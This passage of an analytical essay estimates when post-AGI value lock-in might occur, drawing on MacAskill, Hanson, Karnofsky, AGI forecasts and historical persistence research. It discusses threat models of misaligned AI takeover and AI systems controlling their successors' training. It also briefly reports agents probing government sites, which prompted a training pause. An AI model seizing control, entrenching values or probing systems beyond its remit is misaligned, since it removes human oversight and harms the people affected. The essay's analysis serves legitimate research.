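Values could also become permanent through long-lived rulers. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would be unlikely to end from within.

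Even rulers who expect to die could choose their successors' values. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, so somebody will decide what they value, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because their designers would have made them that way. People in a free society could also design their successors to agree with them. If moral progress depends partly on each new generation seeing moral questions afresh, it could then stop.

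People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make themselves similarly unable to doubt whatever views were respectable at the time. Some preferences would be self-sustaining. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to change back.

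MacAskill's remaining mechanisms reduce outside disruption. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, having invented essentially everything it ever will, no new invention can upset the existing order. Territory could also become much easier to defend than to take, in which case whoever claimed star systems first could hold them indefinitely. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour the richest. The rush to claim them might start early, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

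Most of these mechanisms would make values permanent only in combination with others. Immortal rulers can change their minds, as Hanson points out, unless they also edit themselves to prevent this. An uncrossable border protects a territory from conquest, but the people inside may still abandon their grandparents' values. Values would last longest in a group that held secure territory, designed its successors and had little left to discover.

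Designed successors and the division of space look like the most promising opportunities for campaigners. The attitudes to digital suffering common when people write the goals of the first generations of AGI could persist long after everyone has forgotten their origin. Rules for settling space could determine how many stars go to groups that would permit such suffering.

### Competition and selection

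In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, identifies competition as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and one essay claimed that digital people could make societies stable for billions of years. Hanson criticised that claim on his blog, and Karnofsky conceded that his discussion had been "pretty hand-wavy". The only technical support he cited was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

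Hanson's objection, as Karnofsky describes it, is that a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad. Governments that must survive attacks can't keep whatever values they like. Karnofsky gives three reasons why this pressure might end:

- Whoever develops advanced AI a few months early might gain the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress, and so have no serious rivals.
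- The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

Karnofsky presents these only as possibilities and says he is far from confident. He also argues that permanent competition could make the long-run future predictable anyway. The winners might be beings that work nearly all the time and care about little except resources. He contrasts this with a world in which governments lock in what they choose, and with a "truly dynamic" world whose future stays open, perhaps because somebody deliberately protected its diversity.

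A competitive world might be the worst of the three for the campaigner. Protecting digital workers from suffering would presumably cost money, so a society that did it could lose ground to one that didn't. Competition would then remove her reform and keep it from coming back. Finnveden and colleagues expect such selection to be weak if AGI systems pursue any goal equally well, because a kind regime could then build weapons as well as a cruel one. But even with equally capable systems, the protections would still be an expense, which rivals would avoid unless a treaty bound everyone.

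In his 2022 review, Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing an immortal power that takes over the world and freezes its values with open competition that gradually favours the fittest values. Hanson thinks a takeover would need something like "foom", in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he considers this unlikely. He can easily imagine many immortal beings competing forever. He estimates that even a power that dominated Earth would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

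The point about aliens hardly affects the campaigner, since a lock-in of a billion years would be more than long enough to answer the washing-out objection. Takeover is a more serious problem. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids it by assuming the institution is already dominant, so Hanson's doubts are mostly about whether lock-in is likely. MacAskill's 2025 essay offers other routes to dominance. A country could lock in its values at home and become the leading power later, or keep a stable share of world power. He also argues that if AI speeds up its own development enough, a small lead could become decisive without any sudden jump by a single system. Someone who expects AI progress to be gradual and widely shared has little reason to accept that last argument.

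Hanson adds that attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates its values for centuries before doing anything irreversible. Any authority strong enough to limit competition for that long could also make its own values permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* also acknowledges that keeping bad values out permanently may itself require some stability. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection, though it would need many of the same tools as a dictatorship.

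### Rulers who could but don't

Rulers may be able to preserve their values but choose not to. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals they could never change themselves. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator could reflect at length or give up power. Karnofsky observes that most governments today see their job as improving people's lives, which requires them to keep changing things.

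MacAskill responds with historical examples. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect. Mary I burned Protestants in England, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These examples are good evidence that powerful people often want to suppress rival values, but much weaker evidence that anyone wants the result to last a million years. Most rulers who tried to suppress their rivals could not find out whether they would have stopped.

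Values could become permanent even if nobody wanted that at the start. If AGI sped up research and politics, a few years could bring as much change as several wars and revolutions. Rulers would then want much more stability to survive. Once they had paid for surveillance and loyal AI systems, extending their control might cost little. Medicine that let them live indefinitely would also give them a selfish reason to care about the distant future.

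Karnofsky notes that a society that rejects lock-in can always choose it later, but may never be able to undo it after embracing it for even a few years. Avoiding lock-in therefore requires each new group in power to reject it, unless someone finds a way to make that rejection permanent.

### Why the decisive moment could come early

These arguments don't show that lock-in is imminent. Finnveden and colleagues say that it might not be feasible as soon as AGI exists, because people may need more time to develop systems that are stable enough. MacAskill argues that lock-in could come soon because AGI will probably arrive within decades and then greatly accelerate other research. Civilisation could then develop most of the relevant technologies in years or decades. Someone who rejects either step can still think lock-in is feasible, and even likely eventually, but centuries away.

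MacAskill also thinks the point of no return could come before the technology for permanence exists, through "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses ten years of secure power to gain another 20, and those 20 to gain another 40.

How long this can go on depends on the risk in each term as well as the term's length. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 90% chance of keeping power through each term. It would have about a 17% chance of completing 17 terms, which add up to 1.3 million years. If every term lasted ten years, 17 terms would cover only 170 years. Even with doubling terms, the government would eventually fall if the risk stayed at 10% per term. But if the risk also halved each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

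Many past rulers had ten secure years and wanted more, but they grew old, depended on soldiers who could desert them and faced foreign enemies, so their tools of control didn't keep improving. Escape velocity therefore still depends on the feasibility argument, because the later terms need something like institutions run by AGI. Ordinary police, laws and alliances might be enough for the first term, and MacAskill thinks a group could probably begin such a sequence today.

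Influence from before AGI can therefore matter by shaping who holds power when the sequence begins and what they believe. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose liberal values gained influence as the country grew stronger. He says only that it seems possible for those values to become permanent. The US Constitution also protected slavery when it took effect in 1789, and that protection didn't survive, so it would have been hard to tell at the time which of the founders' values might last.

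An early point of no return gives campaigners less time. Suppose the technology for permanence is 30 years away, but the group that will control it secures its first decade of power 15 years from now. A campaign that needs 20 years to have any effect would be too late to influence who that group is. It might still influence which laws the group makes permanent, because the group could secure its own position first and choose those laws later. By then campaigners would have to persuade a few rulers rather than a whole society. Their best hope might be that some of those rulers had come to care about digital minds before they took power.

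## Forecasts of when lock-in might happen

Whether early influence lasts until lock-in depends heavily on m, the median number of years until lock-in, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of m. Although thousands of people have answered questions about when AGI will arrive, nobody appears to have run a survey or posted a forecasting question about when the values of powerful actors will become fixed.

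Estimating a date for lock-in therefore requires estimating when AGI will arrive, how long after that lock-in would take, and whether it will happen at all. There are many forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but only arguments about the delay between AGI and lock-in, and only a few researchers' personal judgements of the chance that lock-in ever happens.

### When AGI might arrive

The website Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, has two questions on AGI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a fairly easy Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is a person) and do well at a common-sense reading test, school mathematics and an old video game. The other is about the "first general AI", which has to fool judges who spend two hours trying to show that it is a machine, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, write working programs and assemble a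 complicated model car.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is about a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring it to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting nearer events.

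For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, gives the median answer as 2047.

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Median date |
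|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | Second half of 2026 | Somebody announces a weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Somebody announces the first general AI | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
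| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047, if nothing major disrupts science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's date had been late 2029. In its next update, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter again. Its original model estimated how much effective computing power an Automated Coder would need, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a coding task AI systems can complete.

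Definitions probably explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be worse at law than most lawyers, and an Automated Coder might be useless at anything except software. Even small changes of wording matter. Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the answer for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines could presumably do every job too.

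The forecasts also differ in what counts as the arrival of AGI. Metaculus requires a public announcement, so a system that a company kept secret wouldn't count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but a panel might argue about that for years after AGI arrives.

The median answer to that question was 80%, and the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so together they imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. MacAskill's August 2025 essay for Forethought cited a Metaculus forecast of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. The two groups therefore disagree much more about whether AGI will arrive in the next twenty years than about whether it will arrive this century.

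The demanding definitions look more relevant to lock-in. When *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in is feasible, it assumes AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as any given person, which is close to what Grace and colleagues asked about and well beyond what Metaculus requires. Treating November 2030 as the date when permanent institutions become possible assumes that a system that passes the Metaculus tests is good enough or soon will be. But *AGI and Lock-in* also says that AI far below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability, in which case lock-in could start before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

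None of these dates deserves much confidence. In early 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By July 2026 the median had moved back to October 2032, and it then returned to November 2030. That two-year swing is large for an event forecast to be about four years away.

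*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. It also describes a "moving horizon" in old predictions, which tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made, though the dataset is small. The researchers in 2023 put AGI 24 years away, and so did the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026.

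This could mean the experts are repeating an old habit. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, cited in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), gave a median of 2060 for machines that can do almost everything people do. That was 41 years away, so expert surveys haven't always put the date the same number of years away.

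### How long lock-in might take after AGI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse argue for a short lag, because AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, a company can add more of them by buying more chips, and the systems can help design better chips. The world's supply of researchers then grows much faster than any human population could. Loyal robot soldiers and medicine that stops ageing might arrive within one politician's career.

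In an essay that Forethought (2026) published in November, James Tillman gives a reason progress could speed up further. Some recent AI systems keep getting better results when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any one task in training. A company could then spend a very large sum on one important problem, such as finding more efficient ways to train AI, without first training the system on many equally expensive problems. Tillman thinks developers began to master building such systems only in the last twelve months, and perhaps only for some fields.

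The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer lag. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps. Electric motors did little for factories until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and armies also have good reasons to adopt unreliable tools slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control as AI is adopted.

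These positions differ mostly over how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose lock-in needs inventions and institutions that would take 100 years to develop at today's pace. If AI makes all of the work ten times faster, it takes ten years. If 20 of the 100 years are for work that AI can't speed up, such as building factories, running slow experiments and negotiating treaties, the total is 28 years. Making the rest a hundred times faster only reduces the total to about 21. Someone who thinks half of the work must happen at human speed would expect it to take at least 50 years, however capable the AI is.

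Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical evidence that whole economies change slowly, but a ruler who wants to make his values permanent may not need to change the whole economy. He could begin by using AI in the army, the police and the senior civil service, where he might accept errors that would be unacceptable in a hospital. A few powerful institutions could adopt AI much faster than millions of ordinary firms.

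Global value lock-in still requires a dominant power or an agreement among several. *AGI and Lock-in* treats coordination between groups with different aims as a much bigger obstacle than the cost of stability. It adds that AGI might make agreement easier, because rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. If so, the slowest step might be deciding the terms, which could take months in a crisis or many decades if nobody felt urgency.

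Lock-in could also begin before AGI, through MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". The lag between AGI and lock-in would then be zero or negative. A campaigner who plans around the announcement of AGI could gain influence too late to affect which values are locked in.

### Different dates for different rules

There may also be no single date for lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the values of the first human-level AI systems, the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space as separate matters that could become fixed.

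The values of AI systems could be locked in first. Developers choose these values for each new model and can revise them for the next one, so today's choices aren't permanent. The values would become much harder to change once AI systems, rather than people, controlled the training of their successors, or once a government forbade further revision. This might happen within a few years of AGI, or never if people kept control.

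The legal status of digital minds probably depends on when they appear, or when people come to believe that they have. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median chance of 27.5% that digital minds would exist before AGI. They also thought that AGI would make digital minds more likely, perhaps by helping to create them. So they think AGI will most likely come first and digital minds later, if at all.

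Legislators can pass laws on digital minds before any such minds exist. An early law would probably be easy to change, because few people would have money or power at stake. It would be harder to change once companies depended on billions of digital workers, and hardest once AI systems started enforcing it. The campaigner's deadline for this issue could therefore be decades after her deadline for influencing the values of AI systems. But if the values of AI systems became fixed first, those values could largely determine how people and courts later thought about digital minds.

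Expansion into space could lead to lock-in early or late. Nobody can settle other stars yet, but some positions closer to Earth may be taken much sooner. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to lock out its rivals. They also discussed the advantages of starting first, such as access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes.

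A treaty could settle who gets which stars before anyone can reach them. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* finds the case for some early agreements "fairly compelling". At the start of an intelligence explosion, the parties may not yet know who will end up stronger, so they have a reason to agree on terms that benefit everyone, whereas later the stronger parties can demand more. The proposal would limit the share of future resources each party can stake and allow deals to be cancelled if they were clearly based on a misunderstanding. A deal that can be cancelled would fix the division of space less firmly, but it would still narrow the options from the day the parties signed it.

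If governments divide up space before they agree on rules for digital minds, each may be free to set its own rules in its territory. The campaigner would then have to influence every group with territory instead of one global agreement.

### Whether lock-in happens at all

MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is the closest thing to a published probability. It's hard to turn into a chance of lock-in, because very different futures fit it:

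- There could be a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed and a two-in-three chance that nothing does.
- If the future's value depended equally on three unrelated matters, such as the values of AI systems, the treatment of digital minds and the division of space, one of them could be certain to become fixed while the other two stayed open.
- If the future were going to be either good or worthless, with even odds, events this century could move the odds to 79% against 21% without settling anything.

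MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover, so these other causes account for more than a sixth of the total variance. If lock-in were all or nothing, this would imply at least a 17% chance that one of them locks in the future by 2100. But he doesn't give a date within the century or derive the estimate from a model.

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, make much the same argument, so this judgement shouldn't count as a second opinion independent of MacAskill's own. How much it implies depends on the chance of extinction, and estimates of that vary enormously:

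- The median on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1% in early 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 0.1% to 8%.
- In the online discussion that Tremlett organised, MacAskill put the chance of reaching a point of no return this century at somewhere between 1% and 5%. He meant that a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, and no technological species ever evolves again.
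- Moorhouse, in the same discussion, thought the literal extinction of all intelligent life from Earth much less than 1% likely. He counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life.
- Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless there is a well-enforced global ban.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a world of AI systems counts as extinct. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in in a way that could include both human extinction and a permanent AI takeover. Someone who thinks takeover is very likely should therefore expect lock-in too, although that kind of lock-in might leave the campaigner very little to influence.

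Estimates of the chance of takeover vary almost as much. MacAskill's 2022 book put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%, and *My take on What We Owe the Future* put it at 35%. All of these figures are judgements by people who have thought about the question for a long time, but there is no record of past lock-ins to check them against.

Views on this subject can also change quickly. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin reminded MacAskill of an article MacAskill had written about five years earlier, which was sceptical that people today live at an especially important time in history. One section of the interview is headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

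### An early and a late date

An early date for lock-in would be the Metaculus median for the first general AI plus five years for an intelligence explosion. A late date would be the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median plus 40 years, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social change takes decades. The lags of five and 40 years are illustrations, not anyone's forecasts.

| | Early | Late |
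|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | November 2030 | 2050 |
| Lag before lock-in | 5 years | 40 years |
| Lock-in | Late 2035 | 2090 |
| Distance from the end of 2026 | About 9 years | About 64 years |

Early AGI with a long lag before lock-in gives a date of 2070, and late AGI with a short lag gives 2055. In this example, changing the lag moves the date of lock-in by 35 years, while changing the AGI forecast moves it by only about 19. People trying to predict lock-in have mostly worked on forecasting AGI, although the lag may well be the larger source of disagreement.

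Adding medians also underestimates the time until lock-in, because waiting times have long tails. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median wait of four years, and the lag behaves the same way with a median of five years. The median of the total is about 11 years rather than nine. For the late case it is about 76 years rather than 64, which puts lock-in just after 2100.

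These dates assume that lock-in happens, so a person can accept the early date and still think that lock-in will probably never happen. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and lock-in follows it half of the time, the overall chance of lock-in is 45%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving and lock-in follows one time in five, the overall chance is 16%.

### What the pauses of 2026 could change

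In 2026, AI companies began to slow some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and said it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

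A pause of a few weeks would hardly change the date of lock-in. Even the early date is more than 450 weeks away, and a pause at one company delays AGI only if its competitors don't build it first. The delay could also be shorter than the pause, since a company can keep buying chips and planning experiments while training is on hold, and then catch up.

Pauses at the leading company could still lengthen the lag between AGI and lock-in. MacAskill expects a small lead to become decisive during an intelligence explosion. If the leader stops while its rivals continue, several developers may reach AGI at about the same time, which could prevent any one country or company from dominating. Lock-in would then have to wait until the competitors reach an agreement or one of them wins, which might take decades or never happen.

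A lasting limit on the pace of development would matter much more than a short pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators might uncover problems that lead to more pauses, but coordination and international agreements could slow the whole industry.

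If an agreement halved the speed of progress from the end of 2026 until lock-in, AGI would be eight years away instead of four, and the lag between AGI and lock-in would be ten years instead of five. Lock-in would then move from about 2035 to about 2044. A one-year pause before AGI would delay lock-in by only one year. To have its full effect, the agreement would have to hold for 18 years, and governments and companies would be tempted to break it throughout.

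Such an agreement didn't look likely in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump had rejected the idea of slowing AI down. The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved from June 2028, as of June 2026, to September 2027 in the second half of the year. Metaculus users evidently didn't expect any slowdown to outweigh the other news about AI progress.

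A small chance of a long moratorium delays the median date of lock-in less than the average date. A 10% chance of a moratorium that delays AGI by 20 years makes the average date two years later. In the early case, where the waits have a long-tailed distribution, it makes the median only a little over one year later. Someone who plans around the median could therefore largely ignore the possibility of a moratorium, even though her plans would look very different if one happened.

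Although a ban would delay AGI, enforcing it could also bring lock-in closer by creating some of the necessary institutions sooner. Hanson's worry about who would enforce a long reflection applies equally to an authority that polices the world's computer chips for decades.

Governments could instead postpone particular decisions without delaying AGI. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties on digital rights expire unless governments renew them. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the ban lasted until 2050, the division of space would still be undecided 20 years after AGI, unless someone became powerful enough to ignore the ban.

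## What history shows about how long values and institutions last

The chance that an influence survives until lock-in depends on its half-life, h. Most of the examples so far use an assumed value of 20 years. To measure h, a historian would need a list of people who tried to change laws or values, including those whose achievements later vanished without trace. The historian would also need to know which changes other people would eventually have made anyway. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

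Economists have instead looked for past events that still explain differences between places today, which they call persistence. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post about a review of this research, uses a fairly arbitrary minimum of a decade, as it acknowledges. Some of the best-known studies cover several centuries.

### Differences that lasted for centuries

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and in many towns they murdered their Jewish neighbours. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars, to test whether the towns with medieval pogroms were also more hostile to Jews almost 600 years later.

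| | No pogrom in 1348–50 | Pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Average Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Towns with a synagogue where somebody attacked it in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

The first row depends on only 20 towns, 19 with a medieval pogrom and one without, but the other measures show the same pattern. When Voigtländer and Voth combined six of them into one index of antisemitism, towns with a medieval pogrom scored 0.25 to 0.32 standard deviations higher. They got similar results when they compared each town with others about 20 miles away, so regional differences are less likely to explain the pattern.

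A medieval pogrom is still a poor predictor of what a particular town did later. More than nine in ten of the towns with a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s. In the basic regression, medieval violence, town size and the shares of Jews and Protestants together explained only about 5% of the variation in the index.

Persistence was also much weaker in some towns. Voigtländer and Voth found essentially no link between medieval and modern antisemitism in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance in northern Germany, and only a weak link in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Most towns in the study were small and had few newcomers, so children mainly learned their beliefs from people whose families had lived there for generations. Some towns deliberately commemorated medieval attacks. Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968.

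*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests whether the way societies once divided farm work between men and women still has an unintended effect on what people think women should do. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of the fieldwork in societies that used ploughs. Women did more of it where farmers used hoes.

Alesina and colleagues combined records of pre-industrial farming with data on the ancestry of modern populations. In countries where the share of people with plough-using ancestors was one standard deviation (47 percentage points) higher, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 6 points lower. Ancestral plough use explained 6% of the variation between countries. When they compared districts within the same country, the link with women's employment almost disappeared, but the link with attitudes remained.

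Among children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who grew up under the same laws and in the same job markets, those whose ancestors had used ploughs held less equal views about gender. This suggests that families passed on some of the difference.

A difference between countries can persist while attitudes in all of them change greatly. Alesina and colleagues found a similar plough effect in data from the 1950s and 1960s. Yet between 1950 and 1970 the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%, and that 21-point rise is more than three times the plough effect. If the campaigner for digital minds makes her country more compassionate than its neighbours, the gap might last for centuries while concern for digital minds collapses everywhere. What gets locked in depends on how much the people in power care at the time, and we can infer little about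 that from a lasting gap between countries.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn later asked why some groups keep their customs longer than others. They proposed that tradition is a more useful guide when each generation faces much the same conditions as the last. They estimated how much the climate had varied from one generation to the next where people's ancestors lived. Descendants of groups from more variable climates cared less about tradition, and customs such as polygamy and cousin marriage had persisted less strongly among them. The EA Forum's *Cultural persistence* cites their work for the more general point that some traits last for very long periods while others change quickly.

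### Whether the patterns are real

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many results of this kind may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to have similar soil, religion, income and history, so 300 towns don't provide 300 independent pieces of evidence. Two unrelated things can both be more common in the north of a country, and a regression may then show a strong link between them.

Suppose 300 towns fall into 30 groups of ten, and the towns within each group are almost identical. The data then contain only about 30 independent observations, and the margin of error is about three times as large as the standard calculation gives. A t statistic calculated as 5, which would normally be very strong evidence, should be about 1.6, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

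Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of artificial maps of random noise, in which nearby points resembled each other, and regressed one map on the other. The results often looked highly significant, with significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) applied three basic checks to 25 studies from leading journals, and the effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024) repeated this criticism and developed a new regression method to deal with the problem.

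Voth, in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, questions whether such critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. Voth co-wrote the study of medieval pogroms, so he has an interest in the answer. But he concedes that researchers in this field have often credited effects to the wrong cause or searched through their data for significant results, and he wants future work to focus on when persistence breaks down. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, think persistence studies have taught us a great deal, but that some have overcorrected for earlier neglect of history.

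The most useful check for estimating h is Sevilla's *Persistence* (2021), which reanalyses seven studies. These include the work on pogroms and ploughs, a study linking the medieval Church's influence to modern individualism, and another linking the slave trade to mistrust in Africa today. Sevilla corrected the results for the number of outcomes each team had tested, because a team that tests many outcomes will probably find a link by chance. The table gives the size of each correlation in standard deviations, ignoring its direction.

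| Link | Correlation | Main weakness according to Sevilla |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval Church and individualism | 0.49 | No statistical test of cause and effect |
| Ancestral plough use and women's employment | 0.32 | Not significant after the correction |
| Slave trade and mistrust | 0.19 | Depends on data from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria |
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism | 0.11 | Only one outcome still significant after the correction |

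Sevilla found clear signs of the problem Kelly describes in the studies of ploughs and mistrust, but not in those of pogroms and the Church. He also disputes the plough study's evidence from immigrants' children, arguing that some of the factors Alesina and colleagues controlled for distort the result. He finds almost no effect without those controls.

Sevilla still thinks all seven studies provide some evidence of long-term persistence. This seems reasonable because a few of the correlations are far too strong to be noise, and they hold up under most of the checks he tried. But the studies are better evidence that an influence can last for centuries than that a typical influence does.

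### Why effect sizes don't give a half-life

Sevilla combines the seven studies into an average correlation of 0.28 standard deviations. For the studies that tried to isolate cause and effect, the average is 0.11. These figures don't measure the share of an old influence that remains. If they did, 28% remaining after 600 years would imply a half-life of about 330 years, and 11% would imply about 190 years. Either half-life would make the campaigner's prospects look very good.

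This calculation assumes the original influence was exactly one standard deviation, but nobody knows how large it was. The Black Death pogroms may have changed local attitudes a lot, or they may have reflected hatred that was already there. If the attitudes came first, the study measures how long an existing trait lasted rather than how long the effects of a deliberate intervention would last.

The averages are also unreliable. Sevilla ignores the direction of each effect when combining them, so positive and negative errors can't cancel out. The average of 0.11 depends almost entirely on two studies because the other estimates are so imprecise. Researchers also tend to choose traits that seem to have lasted, and journals prefer to publish significant results, so customs that died out within a few decades are rarely studied.

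To find out how fast an influence fades, researchers would need to measure the same trait at several dates. Sevilla compared how long each of the seven effects had lasted with how strong it was, but found no obvious relationship. Medieval pogroms are only very weakly correlated with anti-Jewish riots in 1819, even though those riots took place a century before the violence of the 1920s. Sevilla isn't persuaded by the explanation that prejudice stays hidden until conditions bring it out. He concludes that the evidence can't settle whether historical influence fades, let alone how quickly. He answers the title question of his informal project summary, *Can we influence the values of our descendants?*, with a "very disappointing maybe".

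Even if researchers measured these effects perfectly, the campaigner might not learn how long her own would last. She needs a particular intended effect to last, while researchers studying persistence can count any consequence that is still visible. Farmers who adopted the plough weren't trying to affect women's careers in 2000. Church leaders did deliberately change whom people could marry, but they presumably weren't aiming for modern individualism.

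### How long constitutions survive

Constitutions are a closer match for deliberate reform. Their drafters usually want them to last, and historians can record when each one begins and ends, including those that fail. In their 2009 book on the endurance of national constitutions, the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that a new one has about an even chance of lasting 19 years. Their earlier estimates suggested that roughly a fifth last 50 years.

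If constitutions failed at a constant rate with a half-life of 19 years, about 16% would last 50 years and 3% would last a century. The estimate that a fifth last 50 years is slightly higher, which fits the idea that some constitutions are much more durable than others. The US Constitution, in force since 1789, has lasted far longer than most.

A provision such as a right to free speech can outlast the constitution that introduced it, because drafters of a new constitution often copy from the old one. If half of the provisions carried over each time a country replaced its constitution, the half-life of a provision would be about twice that of a constitution, or nearly 40 years. But a constitution can also stay in force while legislators amend its most important clauses or governments ignore them, so a clause against cruelty to digital minds could survive for a century without protecting any.

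The campaigner might secure something much weaker than a constitutional clause, such as government guidance or a company policy. A minister can withdraw guidance quickly, and a company can change its policies without outside approval. Such measures probably have shorter half-lives than constitutions, although a policy that nobody objects to can last a long time because nobody bothers to change it.

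### The abolition of slavery

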